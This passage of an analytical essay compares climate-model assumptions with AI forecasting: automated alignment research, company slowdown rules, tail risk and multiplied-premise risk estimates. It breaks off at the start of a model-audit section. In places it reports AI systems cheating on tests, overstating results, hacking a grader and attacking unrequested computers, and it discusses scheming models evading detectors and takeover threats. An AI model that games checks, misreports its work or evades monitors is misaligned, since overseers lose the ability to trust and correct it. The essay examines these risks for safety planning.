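The same problems also slow down capabilities research, which is somewhat reassuring. An AI that cheats on coding tests makes it harder for a company to build a better AI, so companies have strong commercial reasons to fix such behaviour. If they learn to check AI work in biology or physics, they can use the same methods on alignment.

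Carlsmith largely accepts the objection that capabilities are easier to check than alignment. He sorts research into three kinds by how people judge it. The first aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text, and is common in capabilities research. The second resembles ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics eventually expose mistakes. The third is conceptual, like philosophy or long-range forecasting, where people can do little except think about whether an argument is right, and often fail to agree. Alignment research includes all three kinds, but more of it is conceptual than in capabilities research. For instance, researchers can measure how often a model cheats on a test, but no experiment can safely show how a superintelligence would behave once it could overpower everyone.

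Mistakes are also more serious in alignment. A company can redo a training run spoiled by an error, but it may not get a second attempt if it relies on a flawed argument that a powerful AI is safe to use.

A hypothetical example shows how much the quality of review could matter. Suppose AI researchers produce 100 findings, of which 20 are wrong, and reviewers accept all the correct ones. If the reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors, 2 of the 82 accepted findings are wrong. If they catch only half, 10 of the 90 are wrong. A safety argument that depends on ten accepted findings has a 78 percent chance of being sound in the first case and a 31 percent chance in the second, assuming that the errors are independent. Producing ten times as many findings doesn't change either figure, so in this example more AI labour makes the argument more reliable only if some of it goes into better checking.

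Carlsmith proposes that AI systems begin with alignment research that experiments can test, much of it on how to check AI systems and their work. They could study how to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, or how to read an AI's intentions from its internal activity. They could also test how far good behaviour generalises. If people can mark physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train an AI on the first level and see whether it does honest work on the second. Success would be some evidence that it would also do honest work on the third. With better tools for checking, people might eventually trust AI with conceptual alignment research.

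Whether this succeeds depends mostly on scheming. An AI that wants to mislead its developers can behave well on the first two levels and not on the third. Training it whenever a detector finds signs of scheming may teach it to evade the detector. Developers can instead keep a detector out of training and use it only to compare training methods. That gives an AI much less opportunity to learn to evade it, but developers would still be selecting for whatever the detector misses. Carlsmith concludes that people have "a real shot" and that failure is unfortunately plausible.

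### Whether the remedy exists yet

Recent tests suggest that AI systems can do much of the labour of research but don't yet have the judgement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence that they could have invented it.

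Both of the models that had not seen the method overstated their results. Epoch AI could tell because this was capabilities research with a clear score, the easiest kind to check. There is no such score for checking whether a conclusion about a future AI's trustworthiness is overstated.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions is a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when a machine repeats their own project. But these researchers were unusually well placed to check the work because they had already spent a long time on the same question, which nobody will have done for a new alignment problem.

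Doing all the engineering for a research project is still a substantial achievement, and it could free human alignment researchers for the parts that need judgement. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has also produced useful tools. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that such tools are the basis for monitors the company already runs on its products. Carlsmith hopes tools of this kind will let people trust automated researchers. Anthropic's team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and it has moved away from its earlier aim of explaining models completely, which proved too difficult.

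None of these results measures automated alignment research directly. Epoch AI's task was about capabilities, and the interpretability tools are largely for checking AI and don't prove that AI can do the checking. AI also improves quickly, so a failure in the summer of 2026 is weak evidence about 2028. Still, the results show that a forecast which includes the remedy assumes something nobody has yet demonstrated. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up capabilities research, but there is no similar estimate for alignment.

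### How far the comparison holds

Nobody seems to have compared these two remedies in print. Both let a plan count work that somebody else must do later, and both make delay look less harmful. A climate model offsets slower emission cuts with more carbon removal, and an AI forecast can similarly offset a faster takeoff with more automated safety researchers.

The two remedies have opposite strengths. Carbon removal works at a small scale, but it is limited by money, land, energy and storage, which don't become much more plentiful when the need for them grows. AI labour is easy to copy, and AI systems become better researchers as they become more capable and more dangerous, so the supply of the remedy could grow along with the need for it. In this respect, automated alignment looks more promising than BECCS, and perhaps more like solar power.

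But solar manufacturers could always tell whether a panel had improved, and anyone who removes carbon can more or less do the same. Smith and colleagues could therefore report 2 million tonnes of removal where earlier plans had implied 11 million. If removal keeps falling short, governments will see it in the annual count decades before 2070 and still have time to cut emissions faster. Failed alignment research, however, can look just like successful research, especially if an AI is hiding the failure. Capabilities research resembles solar power more than any other part of AI does, because it has many scores for measuring progress, and this is a reason to expect it to advance faster than alignment research.

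Partial success also helps less with AI alignment than with carbon removal. A removal program that achieves half its target still takes half the planned carbon out of the air, but a method that makes an AI safe in most situations may fail in the one where the AI could seize control. Late removal is still useful unless the climate has already passed a tipping point, whereas alignment research can't help once people have lost control of AI.

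Anderson and Peters advise pursuing the remedy but planning as if it will fail. This is fairly easy to apply to the climate because a substitute for fossil fuels exists and has become much cheaper. For AI, it would mean developing systems no faster than people can make them safe without automated alignment research. Carlsmith thinks that slowing down is extremely important, but he emphasizes automation so heavily because he worries that much restraint will be hard to achieve.

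## Assumed responses by companies and governments

Slowing AI development requires many companies and governments to act, so anyone who models a slowdown must make assumptions about how they will behave. Assuming that they all act together and at once is convenient because the model then needs only one decision-maker. Climate modellers relied on this assumption for years before they measured how it affected their results.

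The benchmark scenarios in the IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions assume that every country starts cutting immediately under a single worldwide carbon price, with all the main technologies available. A single price minimizes the total cost because emissions are cut wherever doing so is cheapest. Under these assumptions, policies likely to keep warming below 2°C reduce world consumption in 2050 by a median of 3.4 percent, compared with a world that has no climate policy. In scenarios that delayed serious cuts until 2030 and had emissions above 55 billion tonnes that year, costs over the next two decades were a median of 44 percent higher. That median understates the cost of delay because it excludes failed runs, and many models could not reach the target after such a delay.

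Partial participation can cost much more. In the version of DICE that Nordhaus described in *A Question of Balance* (2008), cutting a share $\mu$ of emissions costs an amount proportional to $\mu^{2.8}$. If the countries taking part produce only a share $\varphi$ of the world's emissions, they must cut $\mu/\varphi$ of their own to achieve the same total. The cost becomes

$$\varphi\left(\frac{\mu}{\varphi}\right)^{2.8} = \mu^{2.8}\,\varphi^{-1.8}$$

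in the same units. With half of emissions covered, the same cut costs 3.5 times as much. The participants also can't cut more than everything they emit, so without negative emissions the world can't cut more than half. Nordhaus published this penalty himself, but his optimal policy has every country taking part.

### Slowdown rules in the AI Futures Model

AI forecasters usually begin with the opposite assumption, that nobody reacts. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its published dates. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum writer ronbodkin (2026) notes that the project's model also fixes the growth of computing power in advance, so investment doesn't rise after a breakthrough or fall after a scare. He considers this reasonable over about two years if there is no market crash. To study a slowdown, the forecasters add a rule for it to the model and compare the dates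 with and without that rule.

In December 2026 there was a real company response to work from. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed principles for legislation and announced several voluntary steps. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait.

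The next day, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gave estimates of what these measures would achieve. The Project's online policy explorer uses the AI Futures Model to plot AI capabilities over time under a chosen rule. Lifland links to an example that starts from his own adjusted parameters and includes a leading American company and a Chinese one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately estimates the delay to superintelligence, using the Project's latest takeoff model.

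| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though his figures are medians of wide distributions.

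The waits have more effect because they apply to every new model, and each late model delays the ones it helps to build. Even so, the total delay is less than the sum of the waits. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that there will be six more generations of models once AI begins to improve itself in earnest. Six waits of 14 days would take 84 days, but Gould and Bostock find a delay of less than half that because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

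The estimates in the table assume that companies follow the waiting rule promptly and completely, an assumption much like the single carbon price. Lifland "generously" assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The 14-day figures require the wait to last throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment.

### Why a six-week training delay costs only days

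During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers continue to improve algorithms and the company continues to receive chips, so the training run starts later but with better inputs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress afterwards if it ends suddenly and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been. A short delay to one training run fits both conditions well.

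The company loses the new model's help with research. If that help would make research 6 percent faster, then in 42 days without it the company does 42 days of work at the old pace instead of the equivalent of 44.5, and needs about 2.4 days at the new pace to catch up. This simple calculation, which isn't the Project's, gives a delay of the same size. If the new model would instead double the pace of research, the same six weeks would delay research by 21 days. The 2-to-3-day estimate therefore depends on how much better the next model is at research than the current one, and a similar delay late in takeoff could matter far more.

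Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. His estimate also covers only the later start, which was one part of what Anthropic did. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to projects including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). That could slow capabilities for longer than the delay, and it could make AI safer without changing any date.

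### From days of delay to the risk of disaster

All of these results are dates, so a reader who wants to know whether a 60-day wait makes the world safer must judge separately how much the extra months reduce the probability of disaster. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three things that safe development needs: restraint on capabilities, progress on safety, and the ability to judge risk. The delay estimates measure only the first.

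In Gan's model, a one-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, which gives a rough idea of how much the missing assumption matters. The table below shows the results for shorter delays, first with the same rate of safety progress and then with research half as productive.

| Delay | Chance of catastrophe with Gan's research productivity | With half that productivity |
|---|---|---|
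| None | 75% | 75% |
| 2.5 days | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| 4 weeks | 72% | 74% |
| 3.5 months | 64% | 70% |
| 5 months | 60% | 68% |
| 1 year | 40% | 57% |

The percentages are no more reliable than Gan's assumed productivity figure. The table also treats every month of delay as equally useful, but AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of proposals, argues that time late in takeoff is worth more, because the danger is greater then and more capable AI can help with alignment. A fixed limit on the share of computing power used for research gains most of its time early, while a rule that researchers may use only older models gains more of it late. Two policies with the same total delay could therefore reduce risk by very different amounts.

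Extra time also does not reduce risk by itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier temporary slowdown at Anthropic that companies need to use such time to put "serious preventative controls" in place, which he thought were still missing. Conversely, safety can improve without any delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without changing when capabilities arrive. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point among the rules Gan tested at that budget. The policy explorer would show zero delay for the first policy, even though it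 achieves nearly all of the reduction. This result also depends on an assumed productivity of safety research.

If one company slows down alone, the first dangerous AI arrives when the fastest remaining developer builds it. If a competitor is a month behind Anthropic and doesn't slow down, a rule that set Anthropic back by five months would postpone the first dangerous AI by only one month. The delay could be longer if the competitor had relied on copying Anthropic's work, or shorter if it responded by speeding up. The AI Futures Project makes a similar estimate for countries. It puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. On that estimate, the United States can gain about a year by acting alone.

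Companies may not obey the rule either, or may obey only its wording. If a waiting period applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could release a series of small improvements that each fall below the threshold. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes comparing every version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up. The company would file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor, and the waiting period would start on the filing date.

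Limits on computing power have loopholes. The AI Futures Project describes how a company required to use most of its computing power to serve customers could have a customer generate training data and send it back. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and have an independent auditor check the totals. They concede that the line between the two kinds of work is hard to define.

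Regulators could limit risk directly instead of converting days to risk. In an example from the AI Futures Project, outside assessors hold each of three companies to an average takeover risk of about 1 percent a month, for a total of around 40 percent. But the risk reaches that total after 17 months, slightly less than the 18 months the example gives for a takeoff at full speed. If the rules stretched takeoff to 30 months, the same monthly risk would add up to about 60 percent. A regulator would have to tighten the monthly limit as takeoff slowed to keep the delay from increasing the total risk.

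### How much time would be enough

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down on the grounds that the extra time would now be useful. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong and how to prevent it, and that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

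Amodei gives two reasons for urgency. First, AI progress has been much faster since the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

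Amodei's first plan had three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. The November essay adds the waiting period and legal requirements for risk assessments and outside testing. Amodei still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would give up great benefits and risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he believes people can build AI safely. In his view, the size of the danger depends on how developers and governments behave, and the right choices can make it very small.

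Gould and Bostock point out that the waiting period falls well short of the year or two he asked for. That is a fair objection to the measure on its own, but he presents it as one part of a larger plan and would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". This doesn't contradict Lifland's 2 to 3 days, because Amodei is comparing six weeks with the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. He is describing how far the delay could set Anthropic back in the race, whereas Lifland is estimating how much later dangerous AI would arrive.

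The AI Futures Project mainly disagrees about how much work remains. Lifland writes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that the two countries probably need an agreement. Larsen and Dean call the year gained by the Project's own proposed cap on research computing "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

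If Amodei is right that a year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk, a slowdown in the United States and its allies might be enough. If the Project is right that "many years" are needed, even a perfectly obeyed American rule would not allow enough time. The AI Futures Model can't be used to settle this, because its dates don't depend on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good practice can make AI safe. The Project's estimate is also a judgement about unsolved research.

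Amodei and the Project also disagree about when to stop. Amodei would let governments block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. The Project supports giving governments that power but doesn't want to rely on it to set the pace. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the Project's blog, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so commercial pressure would probably determine the outcome in close cases. Waiting for a model to fail its safety review also leaves little room for error if stopping works less well than expected.

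The Project would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead, while the government tried to slow China down.

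## Probability distributions, multiplied steps and reported medians

Lifland's delay estimates, like most published AI date forecasts, are medians, and most published risk estimates are single percentages. Whoever produces such a number has already decided how likely extreme outcomes are and how to combine the uncertain steps. Either decision can make a disaster look much less likely than the evidence warrants.

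### The dismal theorem

Climate economists argued about how to model extremes before AI risk modellers did. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2007, the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, but could not exclude much higher values. A modeller has to choose a probability curve for those higher values with almost no data. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two curves that agree at 3°C and 4.5°C.

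| Climate sensitivity above | Fat tail (Pareto distribution) | Thin tail (normal distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

At 10°C of warming, the fat-tailed curve gives 20,000 times the probability of the thin-tailed one. A modeller who picks the thin-tailed normal distribution because it is familiar has in effect ruled out such warming.

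Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, had already shown how much this choice can matter. Let $C$ be consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage, as a multiple of today's. With risk aversion $\gamma$, the benefit of one more unit of consumption is $C^{-\gamma}$, which grows without limit as people become poorer. Weitzman asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit in the future. Writing $y$ for $\ln C$ and $f(y)$ for its probability density, the answer is

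$$E[M] = \beta\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\gamma y} f(y)\,dy$$

where $\beta$ discounts future welfare. As $y$ falls, $e^{-\gamma y}$ grows exponentially, so the integral is finite only if $f(y)$ shrinks fast enough to compensate. A normal distribution with a known standard deviation $s$ does shrink fast enough. But nobody knows $s$. Weitzman supposed that people estimate it from $n$ past observations, starting from a prior belief proportional to $s^{-k}$. Averaging over the possible values of $s$ turns the normal distribution into a Student's t-distribution, and far out in its tail

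$$f(y) \propto |y|^{-(n+k)}$$

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so $E[M]$ is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough.

Weitzman did not think people should give up everything they own. He put a floor under consumption, which depends on a number $\lambda$, the value that society places on its own survival, in years of consumption. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\lambda = 100$, the floor is 1 percent of today's consumption, and with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ it is 0.1 percent. The result is then finite, but the "dismal theorem" states that it has no upper limit as $\lambda$ grows:

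$$\lim_{\lambda\to\infty} E[M\mid\lambda] = +\infty$$

This holds for any $n$ and $k$, so the answer depends on the value of civilisation, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

### Replies from Pindyck and Nordhaus

The economist Robert Pindyck argues in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010) that the infinity comes from the utility function as much as from the tail. An extra unit of consumption is worth a great deal to someone close to starvation, but not an infinite amount, so he thinks its value should stop rising at some point. In his example, warming of $T$ degrees reduces consumption to $1/(1+T)$ of its former level, and $\gamma$ is 2. He uses one thin-tailed and one fat-tailed distribution, each with about a 10 percent chance of warming above 4.5°C. The table uses his formulas to give the average value of an extra unit of consumption under different limits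 on that value. Without warming, the average would be 1.

| Loss of consumption at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 94% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

The first row supports Pindyck's surprising claim that a thin tail can justify more spending on prevention than a fat one. His thin-tailed curve makes warming of 2 to 4°C more likely, and those moderate losses matter most when the limit is low. The lower rows support Weitzman, because under the fat tail the answer changes more than twentyfold between a limit at 91 percent and one at 99.9 percent, and no measurement can show which limit is right. Weitzman made this argument in reply to his critics, calling infinity a "side show" that had diverted attention from the lack of robustness.

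Nordhaus attacked the assumptions of Weitzman's theorem. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that under its utility function, society would spend 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. He also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that climate sensitivity cannot be much above 12°C. But a limit on temperature does not limit the damage, as Weitzman had noted in his original paper.

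In his most useful test, Nordhaus measured declines in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of more than half made up 1.1 percent of the sample. If the chance of consumption falling below a fraction $c$ of its former level shrinks in proportion to $c^a$, the expected loss of welfare is infinite only when $\gamma$ is at least $1+a$. Nordhaus estimated $a$ at about 4.2, so $\gamma$ would have to exceed 5. Pindyck puts the usual range for $\gamma$ at 1.5 to 4.

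The margin is smaller than this suggests. For declines of more than 70 percent, Nordhaus's estimate of $a$ is only about 2.4. Weitzman's measure, the value of an extra unit of consumption, becomes infinite once $\gamma$ reaches $a$. Nordhaus's draft gives the threshold as $1+a$ for this measure too, which seems to be a mistake. With the correct threshold, ordinary levels of risk aversion could make the measure infinite. But the largest declines in Nordhaus's data are all from Liberia, so they are weak evidence about the shape of any tail. The data also don't include a worldwide collapse, in which no other country could send help.

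Both critics still wanted policy to take extreme outcomes seriously. Nordhaus suggests repeating an analysis with rarer and rarer events, such as a 1-in-100-year earthquake and then a 1-in-1,000-year one, to see whether the best policy stops changing. *Has Economics Caught Up with Climate Science?* (Gupta, 2020) argues that even DICE can recommend urgent cuts if its damage function rises steeply enough. A damage function that rises too slowly can also cancel the effect of a fat tail. Weitzman calculated that 10°C of warming reduces output by only 19 percent in DICE's 2008 version. After two centuries of 2 percent annual growth, that loss would be equivalent to having grown at 1.9 percent instead. A modeller could therefore give such warming a high probability and still see almost no effect on the result.

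Weitzman's list of other possible catastrophes included "runaway rogue computers", and Nordhaus's included "robotic enslavement". Economists who model AI usually avoid infinities by giving extinction a utility of zero, but their results still lack robustness. Growiec and Prettner's choice of units, for example, lowered the acceptable extinction risk from about 16 percent to 0.28 percent. Pindyck points out that a society facing twelve potential catastrophes might pay 10 percent of GDP to avert any one of them on its own, but could not pay 120 percent to avert them all. This complicates estimates of how much to spend on AI safety.

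### Economic forecasts without collapses

IMF growth forecasts show how much a set of central estimates can leave out. Emmerling and colleagues report that, from 1990 to 2023, the worst forecast made a year ahead was a fall of about 10 percent in a country's total output. Actual output fell by more than half in Iraq in 1991, Armenia in 1992, Libya in 2011 and Macao in 2020.

For output per person, the worst forecast was a fall of 24.6 percent and the worst actual result was a fall of 61.3 percent. The 24.6 percent figure overstates how pessimistic the forecasters were, because the IMF forecasts total output and the researchers converted its forecasts to output per person using each country's actual population growth. No forecast of total output was much below −10 percent, so the rest of the 24.6 percent must come from a jump in population.

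The forecasts may have been good ones, because a good central forecast for a country with a 5 percent chance of civil war describes peace. But the spread of such forecasts is not the range of possible outcomes. Fitting a normal distribution to the results can be just as misleading. Growth in output per person averaged 1.7 percent with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points, so a fall of 61.3 percent is 11 standard deviations below the average. A normal distribution gives such a fall a probability of about 1 in $10^{29}$, but it happened once in about 6,100 observations.

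### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

Estimates of AI risk rarely start from a distribution of outcomes, because there are no past AI catastrophes to fit one to. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (written in 2021, published in 2022) is the best-known estimate that instead multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps. It has six premises about what happens by 2070.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold |
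|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| AI that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% |
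| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1 percent. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of Carlsmith's argument, reports that about a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them is valid even if the premises depend on each other. Multiplying goes wrong if someone estimates each premise separately. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that this affects the third, fourth and fifth premises. The numbers for each case are invented, but their averages match Carlsmith's figures.

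| Premise | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI is much harder to build | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| AI seeks power and does great damage | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| All three | 44% | 0.4% | 22% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 10 percent, less than half the correct 22 percent. With the other three premises included, the total risk is 11 percent, while multiplying averages gives 5 percent. The 11 percent figure is close to Carlsmith's later estimate only by coincidence.

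Dependence between premises can also lower the risk. An early AI disaster might frighten governments into controlling the technology, which would make a permanent loss of power less likely. If two premises have probabilities of 65 and 40 percent and nothing else is known, the chance that both are true could be anywhere from 5 to 40 percent. Multiplying the probabilities gives 26 percent, which is correct only if the premises are independent.

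Carlsmith warns that the result may depend on the number of premises, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who gives six premises 90 percent each gets 53 percent for all six together. If they split each premise in two and give every part 90 percent, they get 28 percent, although the argument is the same. How to divide an argument into premises is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covers much the same ground with a different set of claims, one of which is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

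### Adding up many routes

A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, so Carlsmith describes estimates based on them as lower bounds. Quoting the 5 percent as the total risk from AI leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland complains that the report is framed around how a catastrophe could happen, rather than how humanity might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. He suspects that this biases readers towards low estimates, and mentions a similar concern from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Framing the question around safety can make the risk look high instead. If lasting safety requires five achievements, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of reaching it is only 33 percent.

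In a model with many routes, any one of them is enough for disaster. If there are $n$ independent routes, each with probability $p$, the total risk is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 2 percent probability, the probability that at least one occurs is about 18 percent. No single route looks alarming, and an analyst who studied only one would report about a ninth of the total risk.

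But models with many routes can exaggerate risk for the same reasons that long chains can understate it. Someone who is reluctant to give any route less than 2 percent will get a total risk of 33 percent from twenty routes and 87 percent from a hundred, even if most of the routes are far-fetched. Treating connected events as independent also makes the risk look too low in a chain and too high in a list of routes. Suppose AI is badly misaligned in only a tenth of possible futures, and each of ten routes has a 20 percent chance in those futures and none in the others. Each route still has a 2 percent chance overall, but the total risk is 9 percent, rather than the 18 percent that ten independent routes would give.

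A more careful model combines the two structures. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, does this for a catastrophe that unfolds within minutes to a couple of weeks. A superintelligent AI must exist. It must either already know enough to cause a catastrophe or learn it quickly. It must then quickly turn that knowledge into control over the world, the knowledge and control must be sufficient for catastrophe, and the AI must misuse them quickly. With conditional probabilities, the chance of all this is

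$$p_1\big[p_2 + (1-p_2)\,p_3\big]\,p_4\,p_5\,p_6$$

where $p_2$ is the chance that the AI already knows enough and $p_3$ the chance that it otherwise learns quickly. Luuk gives no probabilities. If $p_2$ were 20 percent and $p_3$ 30 percent, the bracket would equal 44 percent, and leaving out the route in which the AI already knows enough would reduce it to 24.

Luuk uses simulations to argue that slow physical experiments would hold back even a superintelligence. An AI that always chose the most productive experiment needed 902 units of time to finish its research in the physical world, compared with 9.4 in a purely digital setting. But the simulation assumes that intelligence improves only the choice of experiments and never shortens them, which rules out an AI that invents faster tests. Luuk's conditions also describe only a fast catastrophe. A slower disaster is still possible if one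 of them fails, so a low product of their probabilities would not be an estimate of the total risk.

### What simulations hold fixed

Jones's 10 million runs with randomly drawn parameters were a Monte Carlo simulation, a common way to deal with uncertainty. Pindyck notes that modellers who use this method usually treat the equations as known. Like a sensitivity analysis, it therefore cannot reveal an outcome that the equations exclude. It can also miss a rare outcome that they allow. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs.

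A small doubt about the equations can matter more than all the variation in the parameters. Suppose 1 percent of a model's runs end in disaster, but the modeller thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the equations are wrong, in which case the risk would be 30 percent. The overall risk is then 6.8 percent, and 6 of those 6.8 percentage points come from the possibility that the equations are wrong. Weitzman similarly argues that policymakers who cannot decide between a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model should lean towards the fat-tailed one. He compares them to a homeowner with conflicting advice about fire insurance, who should not decide by tossing a coin.

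### Lifland's adjustments for model error

Forecasters can allow for faults in their equations by adjusting the results. Lifland did this in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model's dates for AI that can automate all of a company's coding.

| | Model's output | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Superintelligence within one year of full coding automation | 26% | 30% |
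| Superintelligence within three years | 43% | 60% |

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland says he made the dates later mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and also because a shortage of training data might slow progress. This moved the median by about a year and a half and the 90th percentile by 23 years, so someone who saw only the medians would miss most of the change.

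He thought that unknown mistakes would also tend to slow takeoff, but that there were stronger reasons to expect it to be faster than the model predicted. The model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy, and it does not allow companies with abundant AI labour to switch to research that needs less computing power. His adjustments therefore made the forecast more reassuring about dates but more alarming about takeoff. Quoting only his later median would suggest that he had become less worried overall.

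These adjustments are judgements, and forecasters who use the same model can make them differently. Kokotajlo felt that full coding automation was no more than five years away. The model gave a later date, and he mostly deferred to it because he thought his intuition was probably wrong.

Lifland had some reason to trust his own judgement. The project's previous model gave a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone, but he had said 2030, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. Evidence since then has pointed to earlier dates. If the harder milestone of replacing a company's whole research staff arrives in 2027, as he and his colleagues now expect, both medians in the table were too late and his adjustment increased the error.

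Lifland's full distribution from December 2025 is a better basis for planning than its median alone. It included a 10 percent chance of full coding automation by mid-2027, five years before a government that had prepared only for the median would have expected it. His median takeoff lasted between one and three years, but under his distribution, a safety plan that needed a full year between automated coding and superintelligence would still have had a 30 percent chance of running out of time.

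## How to audit a model

Someone who did not build a model can still check it for hidden assumptions. The ten steps below are in a sensible order and are based mostly on methods that environmental modellers have used for decades. Some take an hour and others take months.

A toy model with invented numbers shows how much each step of the audit can change the result. A government is deciding whether to license an AI technology. With the technology, output grows by 10 percent a year for 20 years, to 6.7 times its starting level. Without it, output grows by 2 percent a year, to 1.5 times. So far the model includes only this growth in output.

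### Step 1: State the decision

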